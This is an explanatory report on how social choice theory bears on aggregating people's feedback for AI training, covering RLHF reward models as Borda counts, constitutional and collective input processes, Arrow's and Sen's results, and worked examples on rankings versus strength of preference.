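# What Information to Admit When Combining Many People's Guidance for AI

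## How collective decisions use people's input, and where AI training does so

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of human writing, and it will then reproduce whatever that writing contains, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers train it further so that it answers questions helpfully, declines some requests and handles contested subjects in a particular way. Much of this further training relies on people's judgments. Paid annotators compare answers, members of the public vote on rules for a chatbot, and survey respondents score what a good reply should contain. These people often disagree, so a developer who wants one model, or a few, needs a procedure for turning their opinions into one pattern of behaviour.

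Social choice theory is the study of such procedures. It began with eighteenth-century French work on voting, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Its central dispute, which AI developers now face too, is over what information a procedure should use. People can simply rank the options. They can also report how strongly they feel, give grades, state their reasons, or discuss the question before answering. A procedure might also consider people's needs and rights, whether or not anyone mentions them.

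In this report, a participant is anyone whose guidance a developer collects, and an option is anything the participants judge, whether a model's response, a written principle or a whole policy of behaviour. A profile is the full list of inputs, one from each participant. An aggregation rule assigns a collective choice, ranking or policy to every profile it accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines such a rule only as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so two sets of instructions that give the same output for every input count as the same rule. A developer can therefore apply an aggregation rule without having written one down.

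Ordinal information covers which options a participant prefers to others, but not by how much. Cardinal information also covers how the gaps between one participant's preferences compare in size. For example, she may prefer her first choice to her second much less strongly than she prefers her second to her third.

### Comparing responses

Collective decisions arise throughout the development of an AI system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find them when developers decide whether to build a system for a given purpose, select training data, handle annotators who label the same item differently, and choose what to optimise. A few people at the developer usually make these decisions, and they weigh conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all. Two stages of development have received most of the attention because at those stages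 developers already ask many people what a model should do.

The older of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer takes a prompt, generates two or more responses, and asks an annotator which is better. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives any response a number meant to predict human approval. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which

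P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Under this formula, the chance that an annotator picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's. A difference of zero gives a 50 percent chance, a difference of about 0.4 gives 60 percent, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90 percent. The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a second penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

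The formula assumes a single true score for each response and treats disagreement as noise around it, which is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic. When annotators hold different values, there is no single score to recover, and the fitted scores are a compromise between the annotators. The procedure involves no explicit vote, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealised conditions the fitted scores rank responses exactly as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method, would. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the aggregation in ordinary RLHF as "rather intransparent or flawed". Some developers also aggregate earlier, replacing several annotators' answers on a pair with the majority answer before fitting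 the scores, so a 55 to 45 split and a unanimous verdict enter the training data identically.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the limits of the analogy between RLHF and an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are endless, each annotator sees a tiny sample, and the annotators may not be representative of the public. The developer also has a different aim, which is to produce a function that can score responses nobody has judged yet. The reward model therefore has to both predict the many missing preferences and combine the preferences of different people. Dai and Fleisig observe that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on prediction.

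### Writing principles

The other way people's input enters training is through a document. In constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model applies them. Conitzer and colleagues describe two uses of the list. To make example answers, the developer draws a principle, has the model revise its answer to follow it, and repeats this with further principles. The prompt and the final revision become training data. To make comparisons, the developer shows a model two responses alongside some of the principles and records the probability it assigns to each being the better one. These probabilities replace an annotator's choices in fitting a reward model. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution it released in January 2026 to train its commercial Claude models,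 both for synthetic data and for ranking responses.

A constitution greatly reduces the number of human comparisons a developer needs, but people can still disagree about which principles it should contain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the switch to a constitution as a change of ballot, from comparisons between responses to constraints on behaviour. It lists two open questions, whose principles to include and what to do when they conflict. The developer's own staff answered both for the first constitutions. The method in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) opens the first question to the public by gathering principles on Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation, and then fine-tunes a model to follow them. In the exercise behind it, described in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023),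 about 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps a comparable document called the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as evolving guidance open to public feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four candidate responses to each of several prompts on contested topics and explained their choices, but were not asked to read the Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the remaining disagreement.

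Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report in *CoVal* that after each ranking, the same participants also rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant "do this", a negative one meant "avoid this", and the size showed how much they cared. They could also add their own criteria, which no one else rated. One sitting thus produced ordinal, cardinal and reasoned input about the same prompt. But participants gave these ratings to features of a response, such as citing evidence or staying neutral, and not to any of the four responses themselves.

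### Arrow's theorem

The best-known reason to collect more than rankings is a proof that people's rankings alone are not enough to produce a collective ranking that meets a few modest demands. The difficulty appears with three people and three options.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | A | B | C |
| Participant 2 | B | C | A |
| Participant 3 | C | A | B |

Participants 1 and 3 prefer A to B, participants 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and participants 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each participant in the table ranks the options consistently. Whichever option the group picks, two of its three members would prefer the same other option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

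Majority voting is only one rule, and one might hope for a cleverer one. Arrow asked whether any rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking could meet five conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, however much people disagree.
- Ordering: the result must be a proper ranking. It compares every pair of options, and if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
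- The weak Pareto principle: if every single participant prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the collective ranks A against B depends only on how participants rank A against B. A change of heart about C must not flip it.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

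With two or more participants and three or more options, Arrow proved, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails only the second.

The three-person pattern also appears in a standard proof. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Any decisive group of at least two people can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks A over B over C, the second ranks C over A over B, and everyone outside the group ranks B over C over A. The whole group prefers A to B, so the collective ranking must put A above B. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part on that pair against everyone else. Otherwise C is level with A or higher, and therefore above B, so the ranking agrees with the second part on C and B against everyone else. By independence, the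 same result holds in any other profile with the same preferences on that pair, and some further steps using Pareto extend it to all pairs. Every decisive group of at least two people therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leads to a single decisive person.

Designers of voting methods mostly respond by giving up independence. Many rules then become possible, and they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues construct an example with 23 voters in which three respectable rules choose different winners from the same ballots. The Borda rule ranks C over B over A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks A over B over C. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle at its narrowest majority, ranks B over C over A. The alternative is to keep Arrow's conditions and let rules use information beyond rankings.

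### One profile, two situations

Rankings pose a second difficulty, which can arise even without cycles. Suppose a user asks a chatbot a delicate question, and the developer can have it answer directly (A), answer cautiously (B), or refuse (C). Of a hundred people who judge these options, sixty rank A over B over C, and forty rank C over B over A. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 to 40, so the majorities don't form a cycle.

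How much each person values an option can be expressed as a number, with 1 for their first choice and 0 for their last. In case I, everyone values the cautious answer at 0.9, almost as much as their first choice. In case II, everyone values it at 0.1, barely more than their last choice.

| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in case I | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Total in case II | 60 | 10 | 40 |

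The cautious answer is a compromise that nearly satisfies all hundred people in case I, but in case II it pleases nobody and has the lowest total of the three. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must return the same answer in both. Anyone who judges by totals will find that answer wrong in at least one case. Returning A gives up a third of the achievable total in case I, and returning B gives up five sixths in case II.

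A standard reward model has the same problem, even though it outputs numbers. If each of the hundred people compares every pair once, always choosing in line with their ranking, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the results scores A about 0.27 above B, and B about 0.27 above C, in both case I and case II. The 0.27 reflects how the hundred people divide, 60 to 40, though it looks like a strength of preference. It would be the same whether all of them were passionate or all of them nearly indifferent.

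Later training can amplify the gap. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × its score), where β is larger when the developer allows more drift. The odds of the direct answer over the cautious one rise by a factor of 1.3 at β = 1 and by a factor of 15 at β = 10.

### What a rule must ignore, and on what grounds

In 1970, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed specifying which profiles count as containing the same information and requiring a rule to treat those profiles alike. A rule's informational basis is in effect a list of differences the rule must ignore. On Arrow's basis, which admits only rankings, the list is long, because replacing any participant's numbers with others in the same order must not change the collective result. Changing 1, 0.9, 0 to 1, 0.1, 0 keeps the order, so cases I and II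 count as one case. A wider basis has a shorter list, but even a rule that adds up welfare ignores something, since multiplying everybody's numbers by ten only changes the unit, like switching from centimetres to millimetres. Several bases lie between these two, and they differ in what they let a rule compare within one person and between people. The totals in the table need a fairly wide basis, because they treat one participant's 1 as equal to another's.

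People want a difference on the list for various reasons, and much of the misunderstanding in arguments about the list comes from confusing those reasons.

One may hold that the difference between cases I and II is meaningless. Arrow took this view when he published the theorem. He wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and he saw no meaning relevant to welfare in measuring one person's utility either. On this view, the decimals are an artefact of notation, and both cases describe the same situation. Answering it would require a theory of what the numbers measure, not a better questionnaire.

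One could instead argue that the difference is real but that people's input does not reveal it. An annotator with two buttons, "left is better" and "right is better", cannot report that B is nearly as good as A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's restriction is easiest to accept for voting because officials often cannot get more than an ordering from voters. If the annotation tool is the obstacle, the developer can add a slider. But Dai and Fleisig raise the possibility that people do not know their own utilities, in which case no tool will extract them.

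One may also accept that the difference is real and on record but think it illegitimate to use. Anonymity is the plainest example. Under an anonymous rule, the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots, even when it is known who cast which ballot. The encyclopedia gives a subtler case, from the philosopher Daniel Hausman's criticism of comparing people's welfare by setting everyone's best outcome equal and everyone's worst outcome equal. By this method, a person of modest tastes is as well off with cheap food as another person is with caviar, and it is far from obvious that fairness permits treating them as equally well off. Cases I and II use this method, with 1 for everyone's favourite and 0 for everyone's last choice.

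Arrow's independence condition bars a rule from using people's views of C when it ranks A against B, even though those views are meaningful and recorded on the ballots. Defending the condition therefore requires a reason of the third kind or a practical one, such as that letting C matter creates openings for manipulation. Election norms also don't automatically apply to AI. Conitzer and colleagues, for example, leave open whether a developer should give more weight to experienced evaluators, which anonymity forbids.

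### Votes and evidence

Which information a rule may legitimately ignore depends heavily on the participants' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the developer's own staff and try to answer as the staff would. Disagreement among annotators is therefore error, and no collective decision takes place. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project came close to this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft threshold for choosing annotators.

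On the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it could not find out by itself, such as a fact or what a community believes or prefers. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work under this model because the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. On the authority model, participants have the authority to decide the matter, as a sort of "mini-legislature", because they are a random or representative sample of the public. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it matches any independent truth.

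These roles call for different designs. A developer who wants evidence about medical accuracy should choose annotators for their expertise, can reasonably treat agreement among them as a sign of quality, and can reduce their answers to a majority label. One who wants evidence about community attitudes needs a representative pool and should keep the percentages, because the aim is to learn how opinions are distributed. One who wants an authoritative decision also needs a representative pool, should not discard dissenters, and must defend the counting method as fair. The wording of the question also depends on the role. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" elicits evidence, while "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" elicits a decision.

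In the example of the hundred people and the delicate question, sixty ranked the direct answer above each alternative. If the rankings are votes, a developer who ships the cautious answer because it guesses that everyone values B at 0.9 has overruled those sixty based on its own estimate. If the rankings are evidence of how well each option would serve people, the 0.9 is the most important fact in the case, and a developer who could have learned it but didn't try has inquired poorly. Treating rankings as votes can still take strength of preference into account, since a ballot can ask for scores, and scores that people knowingly cast under a published rule are votes too. But it excludes any strength of preference that the developer infers without people's knowledge.

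Coyne thinks people's input can sometimes serve as both authority and evidence. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, both because it tends to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors. In Coyne's view, input cannot serve as both authority and extension, because a pool screened for agreement with the developer has lost the independence that gave it standing. Real exercises do not always make clear which role participants have. OpenAI presented its survey under the heading that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. After an internal review, it adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set others aside. By Coyne's criteria, OpenAI used the thousand participants' answers as evidence and kept the authority itself.

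### Choosing what to ask for

Someone must decide what form participants' answers will take, whatever role they have. Conitzer and colleagues propose that input should be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and of a type that developers can use to align a system. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy for people to do and for developers to process, but it reveals nothing about values. Ranking neural networks by inspecting their internal weights would give developers a usable signal, but no human could do it meaningfully. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative, but Conitzer and colleagues judged in 2024 that existing methods could not use them.

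That last judgment soon became outdated. In its 2025 survey, OpenAI had a reasoning model read participants' rankings and written justifications, propose changes to the Model Spec, and keep those that brought the Spec closer to the rankings. Conitzer and colleagues had themselves outlined how a language model could turn a person's free-form remarks into numerical ratings. As language models improve, the third test rules out fewer formats, so the choice depends more on the other two.

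Rankings of A, B and C are natural to give and well suited to training, but they aren't informative enough to distinguish case I from case II. Asking each person to place the cautious answer between 0 and 1 would distinguish the cases, if people find such a number natural to give and mean roughly the same thing by it.

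## The view that rankings are enough

Two participants who both place the cautious answer at 0.9 may mean different things by it, because one may care a great deal about how chatbots behave and the other hardly at all. The oldest argument for collecting only rankings is that nobody could ever detect such a difference.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) made this argument against a popular case for redistribution, which held that each extra pound matters less to a person the more he has, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise about a single person but rejected the step to comparing two people. Observers who disagree about whether someone prefers n to m can ask him, or offer him both and see which he chooses, but no test will settle whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000. Each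 man can look only into his own mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction.

Robbins knew that people compare one another's satisfaction every day, but he thought these comparisons rested on convention, such as the assumption in Western democracies that people in similar circumstances are capable of equal satisfaction. If a visitor insisted that members of his caste felt ten times as much as everyone else, one could call him hateful but not show that he was wrong. Robbins still allowed a government to weigh one person's gain against another's, for convenience or on moral principle, as long as it did not present the result as science. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds up participants' scores is making a moral decision about how much each person's score of 0.9 counts.

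Arrow goes further and holds that such comparisons have no meaning at all. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, disputes this, while granting that evidence alone cannot settle them. According to *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022), Arrow and the economist Paul Samuelson basically took a preference ordering to be the most one could elicit even from a single person. The reason, according to Maskin (2024) in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, is that offering someone a choice between x and y reveals which he prefers, but no known experiment reveals by how much. Economists can measure attitudes to risk by offering lotteries, but these attitudes are not the same as strength of preference. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk should count morally when the options themselves involve no chance.

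### Equal say and honest answers

Some people would defend rankings even if strength of preference were easy to measure, because rankings give every participant equal say. They think a participant should not get more say over a chatbot for feeling things intensely or for habitually using the ends of a rating scale.

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports this position when there are only two options. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that treats all participants alike, treats both options alike, and ensures that an option that is tied or winning will win if someone switches to it. An annotator comparing two responses faces this kind of choice. But the theorem assumes that ballots record only which option, if either, a person prefers, so it cannot show that ballots should record nothing else.

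It is also hard to exaggerate in a comparison. Suppose a participant privately rates one response 6 out of 10 and the other 5. If the developer adds up scores, the participant can help her preferred response more by reporting 10 and 0. If the developer asks only which is better, she cannot exaggerate, and under majority rule she gains nothing by lying. Maskin considers scores much more open to misreporting for this reason, though he grants that people can also gain by misreporting a ranking when there are three or more options.

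Finally, comparisons are easy to make. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) attributes part of RLHF's appeal to the fact that picking the better of two answers is simpler than ranking many or writing a model answer. Halpern and colleagues add that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Neither point is a reason against asking for a quick rating of each response, which also requires only recognition.

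### The rule inside a reward model

A developer who accepts these arguments and fits a reward model to comparisons has still chosen a voting rule. In idealised conditions it is the Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a participant ranks it above another option. In the example of the hundred people and the delicate question, the options score as follows.

| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
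|---|---|---|---|
| From the 60 who rank A over B over C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| From the 40 who rank C over B over A | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 50% | 40% |

These totals are the same in case I and case II. Each option faces two rivals in each of a hundred rankings, so the last row divides its total by 200 to give the share of comparisons it wins. Borda scores appear in this form in reward modelling.

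The theorem assumes that the developer knows, for every pair of responses, what share of participants prefers each one, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Under those conditions, the scores that best fit the Bradley-Terry formula rank responses by their Borda scores. The proof has three steps.

1. Raise the score r(y) of one response slightly. The total penalty changes in proportion to the average, over all responses z that y meets, of

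   (predicted chance that y beats z) − (actual share preferring y to z).

2. At the best-fitting scores, no small change can reduce the penalty, so this average is zero. Each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one, which is its Borda score.

3. The predicted average win rate depends only on r(y) and on a list of opponents that is the same for every response, if each response's meeting with itself counts as a tie. It always rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

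With the scores fitted to the hundred people's comparisons, the formula predicts that A beats B 57 percent of the time and C 63 percent of the time. The true figure is 60 percent in both cases, so each prediction is wrong but their average is right. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave the identity in step 2 in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an option backed by a narrow majority. Critics complain that it rewards blandness. Neither description fits the delicate question, where the cautious answer finishes second even though nobody ranks it last.

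Real reward models satisfy the theorem's conditions only roughly. A single set of parameters scores every response, so an adjustment that fits one comparison disturbs others. Halpern and colleagues prove that, as a result, a reward model that adds up weighted features can give the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. They do not show that such cases are common, but the Borda rule never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less.

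### Guessing at strength of preference

The Borda rule has a utilitarian defence that Robbins would not have offered. A developer who wants the largest total welfare but has only rankings cannot tell whether the gap between a person's first and second choices is bigger than the gap between her second and third, so the natural guess is that the gaps are equal. Adding up these guesses gives the Borda rule. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, therefore reads the rule as the judgement of a utilitarian "faced with very limited information".

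In the delicate question, assuming equal gaps between ranks gives the cautious answer, B, a value of 0.5, so the totals are 60 for A, 50 for B and 40 for C. A developer who thought cases I and II equally likely would expect the same totals, since B's total is 90 in one case and 10 in the other. The direct answer, A, is then the best choice. But if the developer had reason to believe that people typically value a cautious answer above 0.6, B would be the better choice given the same rankings.

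Anyone who agrees with Arrow that the comparisons are meaningless must reject Roberts's reading, because there would be nothing to guess. The reading suits people who think the information exists but is unavailable, and they have no reason to refuse that information if someone finds a reliable way to collect it.

The guess also uses information that Arrow's independence condition forbids, because Borda estimates the gap between two options by counting the others that a participant ranks between them. Maskin thinks the condition is at fault. Its main justification is that it prevents spoilers, which he illustrates with the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. If only first places count, Trump wins even though 60 percent prefer Kasich to him,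 because Rubio takes first places from Kasich. Under a rule that satisfied independence, Rubio's position could not affect the order of the other two.

Maskin's next example involves no spoiler.

| | 45 participants | 55 participants | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | X over Z over Y | Y over X over Z | X 145, Y 110, Z 45 |
| Profile 2 | X over Y over Z | Y over X over Z | X 145, Y 155, Z 0 |

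Everyone ranks X and Y in the same order in both profiles, yet Borda puts X first in one and Y first in the other. Independence rules this out. But Z takes no first places from X or Y, and Maskin argues that Z's position is evidence of how strongly the 45 prefer X to Y. A participant's values for the three options can be ordered as high, middle and low. If she ranks Z between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is the full range from high to low. If she ranks Z above or below both, X and Y have neighbouring values and the gap is smaller. An observer with no prior reason to distinguish the options should therefore expect the 45 to prefer X to Y more strongly in profile 1 than in the other profile.

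Under his modified condition, the collective order of X and Y may depend only on which of them each participant prefers and how many options she ranks between them. This still excludes spoilers. Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition along with several requirements that nearly all familiar voting methods meet, such as treating all participants alike and all options alike. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters by adding a requirement that small changes in preferences should not matter too much.

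The theorem is awkward for anyone who chose rankings to avoid comparing people. Maskin notes that under the Borda count, one person who ranks X two places above Y exactly cancels two people who rank Y one place above X. This compares people, even though none of his conditions is about comparing them. A follower of Robbins can call it a convention for counting ballots, but then needs a reason other than welfare to choose that convention.

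Other rankings-only rules do not depend on Z's position. If developers replace split votes with the majority answer before fitting the scores, the result in the idealised case is the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This rule puts Y first in both profiles, so in profile 1 a seemingly routine data-cleaning step determines which response the model learns to favour.

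### Near-duplicate responses

Now suppose that Z is X with one adjective changed, and that everyone finds X slightly better worded. With only X and Y as options, Y wins by 55 to 45. Adding Z produces profile 1, where X wins by 145 points to 110, with 100 of X's points coming from ranking above Z.

Maskin's inference fails here too. The 45 rank Z between X and Y because Z is almost identical to X, so their ranking is not evidence of how far apart X and Y are. Maskin assumes an observer who cannot tell the options apart, and he defends this assumption by imagining a society that adopts its voting rule long before it knows the candidates. A developer may also choose a procedure in advance, but it can read the responses before it counts the votes.

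Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways, and that how many wordings of an answer enter the data depends partly on sampling and filtering. If annotators split evenly between X and its paraphrase, Y would keep its lead in this small example. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning can go wrong even when annotators barely distinguish the copies. Each copy adds comparisons against the same kind of response, so any response that does well in those comparisons gains. Adding a new response can therefore shift the learned scores non-negligibly, however similar it is to an old one.

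Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions of art scored highest. Because both the annotators and the duplicates were artificial, the test shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does, as the researchers acknowledge.

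A defender of rankings could replace Borda with another rule, such as a maximal lottery, which assigns each response a probability so that no other set of probabilities would win more head-to-head comparisons against it on average. When one response beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability, so Y wins with or without the paraphrase. In the three-person cycle, each option gets a probability of one third. Exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

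Procaccia and colleagues instead repair the reward model by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They treat responses as points in a space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their illustration, three responses at the corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth is added close to one of the 0.375 corners, the two neighbours share 0.42, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. Training multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In the Paris test, this kept the average scores for all three topics roughly the same after the duplicates were added.

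In addition to rankings, this repair requires the developer to supply a way of placing responses in a space, a measure of distance between them, and the boundaries of the space. The proof that the repair works assumes that each annotator values nearby responses similarly, and whether that holds depends on the distance measure. Adding "not" to medical advice barely changes the text, but a measure that treated the two versions as near-duplicates would reduce the weight of a very important comparison.

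## The view that strength of preference should count

Down-weighting near-duplicates gives a rule information about the responses, whereas Sen wanted to give it information about the people, above all how much each of them stands to gain or lose. In his 1998 Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen traces Arrow's impossibility result to a shortage of such information. Arrow never assumed that a collective decision has to be a vote, but his conditions together imply it, because they allow only rules that respond to the votes for and against each option and to nothing else about it.

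Sen accepts such rules for elections, referendums and committees. He thinks they are unsuitable for judging how well an outcome serves a society, partly because people who don't vote have interests too, and partly because votes don't show how well off anyone is. Suppose three people are dividing a cake and each wants as much as possible. A proposal to take part of one person's slice and share it between the other two wins by two votes to one, whether that person had most of the cake or hardly any.

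### The social welfare functional

Sen replaced Arrow's kind of rule with the social welfare functional. It takes a utility u(x, i) for every option x and every person i, which is a number measuring how well the option serves that person, and produces a ranking of the options. For the hundred people and the delicate question, the input would be 300 numbers instead of a hundred rankings.

Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. Independence now requires the collective order of A and B to depend only on everyone's numbers for A and B. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that Arrow's original condition is stronger because it also bans using anything but rankings. In Sen's framework, one can drop the ban and keep the requirement.

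An invariance condition lists the changes to the numbers that the rule must ignore. The list also determines which statements about welfare are meaningful. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, count a comparison as meaningful if none of the listed changes can change whether it is true.

In the table below, a is any number and b is any positive number. A subscript i means that the number may differ from person to person.

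| What a rule may use | Changes to u that must not matter | A sentence that is meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any change that keeps each person's own order | Ana prefers A to B. |
| Each person's own gaps | aᵢ + bᵢu | Ana's gap between A and B is wider than her gap between B and C. |
| Gains across people | aᵢ + bu | Ana would gain more from a move from A to B than Ben would lose. |
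| Levels across people | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Ana is worse off under A than Ben is under B. |
| Gains and levels (full comparability) | a + bu | The difference in welfare between Ana and Ben is twice as large under A as under B. |
| Gains, levels and a fixed norm | bu | Ana is below the norm under A. |

The formula a + bu works like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where a is 32 and b is 1.8. The conversion moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but a rise twice as large as another stays twice as large. If only each person's own gaps are meaningful, it is as if everyone had a thermometer with its own zero and its own size of degree. Comparing gains between people requires all the thermometers to have degrees of the same size. Full comparability also requires the same zero, though the zero need not stand for anything. A fixed norm gives the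 zero a meaning, as the freezing point of water does for Celsius.

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) applies these conditions to automatic control systems that affect many agents. It treats the choice among the conditions as a statement about how well the designer knows and can compare the agents' real preferences.

### Why each person's own gaps are not enough

A cautious developer might ask each participant how the gaps in their own preferences compare in size, without comparing one participant's gaps with another's. Sen proved in 1970 that a rule using only this information must still have a dictator if Arrow's other conditions stay in place.

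The obstacle to counting strength of preference is independence, which allows a rule to use only two numbers per person when it orders A and B. A participant needs at least three options to say that one gap is wider than another. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) shows algebraically that a suitable choice of zero and unit can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order.

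Rescaling each person's numbers in case I gives the case II values for A and B. In case I, each of the sixty people who like the direct answer values A at 1 and B at 0.9. Multiplying their numbers by 9 and subtracting 8 leaves A at 1 and lowers B to 0.1. Each of the other forty values A at 0 and B at 0.9, and dividing by 9 gives 0 and 0.1. These changes only move each person's private zero and unit, so they must not affect the rule's result. The rule must therefore put A and B in the same order in both cases, even though B is close to ideal for everyone in case I and nearly worthless to everyone in case II. The changes also alter the numbers for C, which drops from 0 to −8 for the sixty, but under independence those numbers cannot affect the order of A and B.

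The other solution is to give up independence, as the Borda rule does. Many social choice theorists now describe this as an alternative to comparing people. Baccelli thinks the contrast is misleading, because a rule that uses other options to decide how to rank two options is comparing people in some way.

### Comparable gains and the sum of utilities

In case II, the utilitarian rule, which picks the option with the largest total, chooses the direct answer. Now suppose we double every number belonging to the forty people who prefer a refusal.

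| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case II | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Case II with the forty people's numbers doubled | 60 | 14 | 80 |

The rule now chooses C. If each person's unit were arbitrary, the doubling would have changed the decision without changing anything real. The utilitarian rule therefore needs a common unit, so that 1 means the same gain for everyone. It does not need a common zero, since adding 5 to each of the forty people's original numbers raises all three totals by 200 and leaves A in the lead.

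If a rule may compare people's gains but nothing else, the only rules that meet Arrow's other conditions are weighted sums, in which each person's utility counts with a fixed weight. If the rule must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal and the rule is a plain sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove the result for the plain sum by adapting an argument by the mathematician John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty.

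Suppose option X gives three people utilities of 5, 2 and 2, while option Y gives them 1, 4 and 4, so both total 9. The proof repeats two operations that cannot affect how the rule orders X and Y. The first rearranges each list in increasing order, which is allowed because the rule ignores names. The second subtracts the same amount from a person's utility under both options, which is allowed because each person's zero is arbitrary.

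| Operation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 4 |
| Rearrange | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 4 |
| Subtract the smaller number in each position | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Rearrange | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Subtract | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Rearrange | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The two lists are now identical, so the rule must have ranked X and Y as equally good from the start. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. If X's total is higher, one can subtract the same amount for everyone under X until the totals match. The reduced X ties with Y, and everyone prefers the original X to the reduced one, so X must rank above Y.

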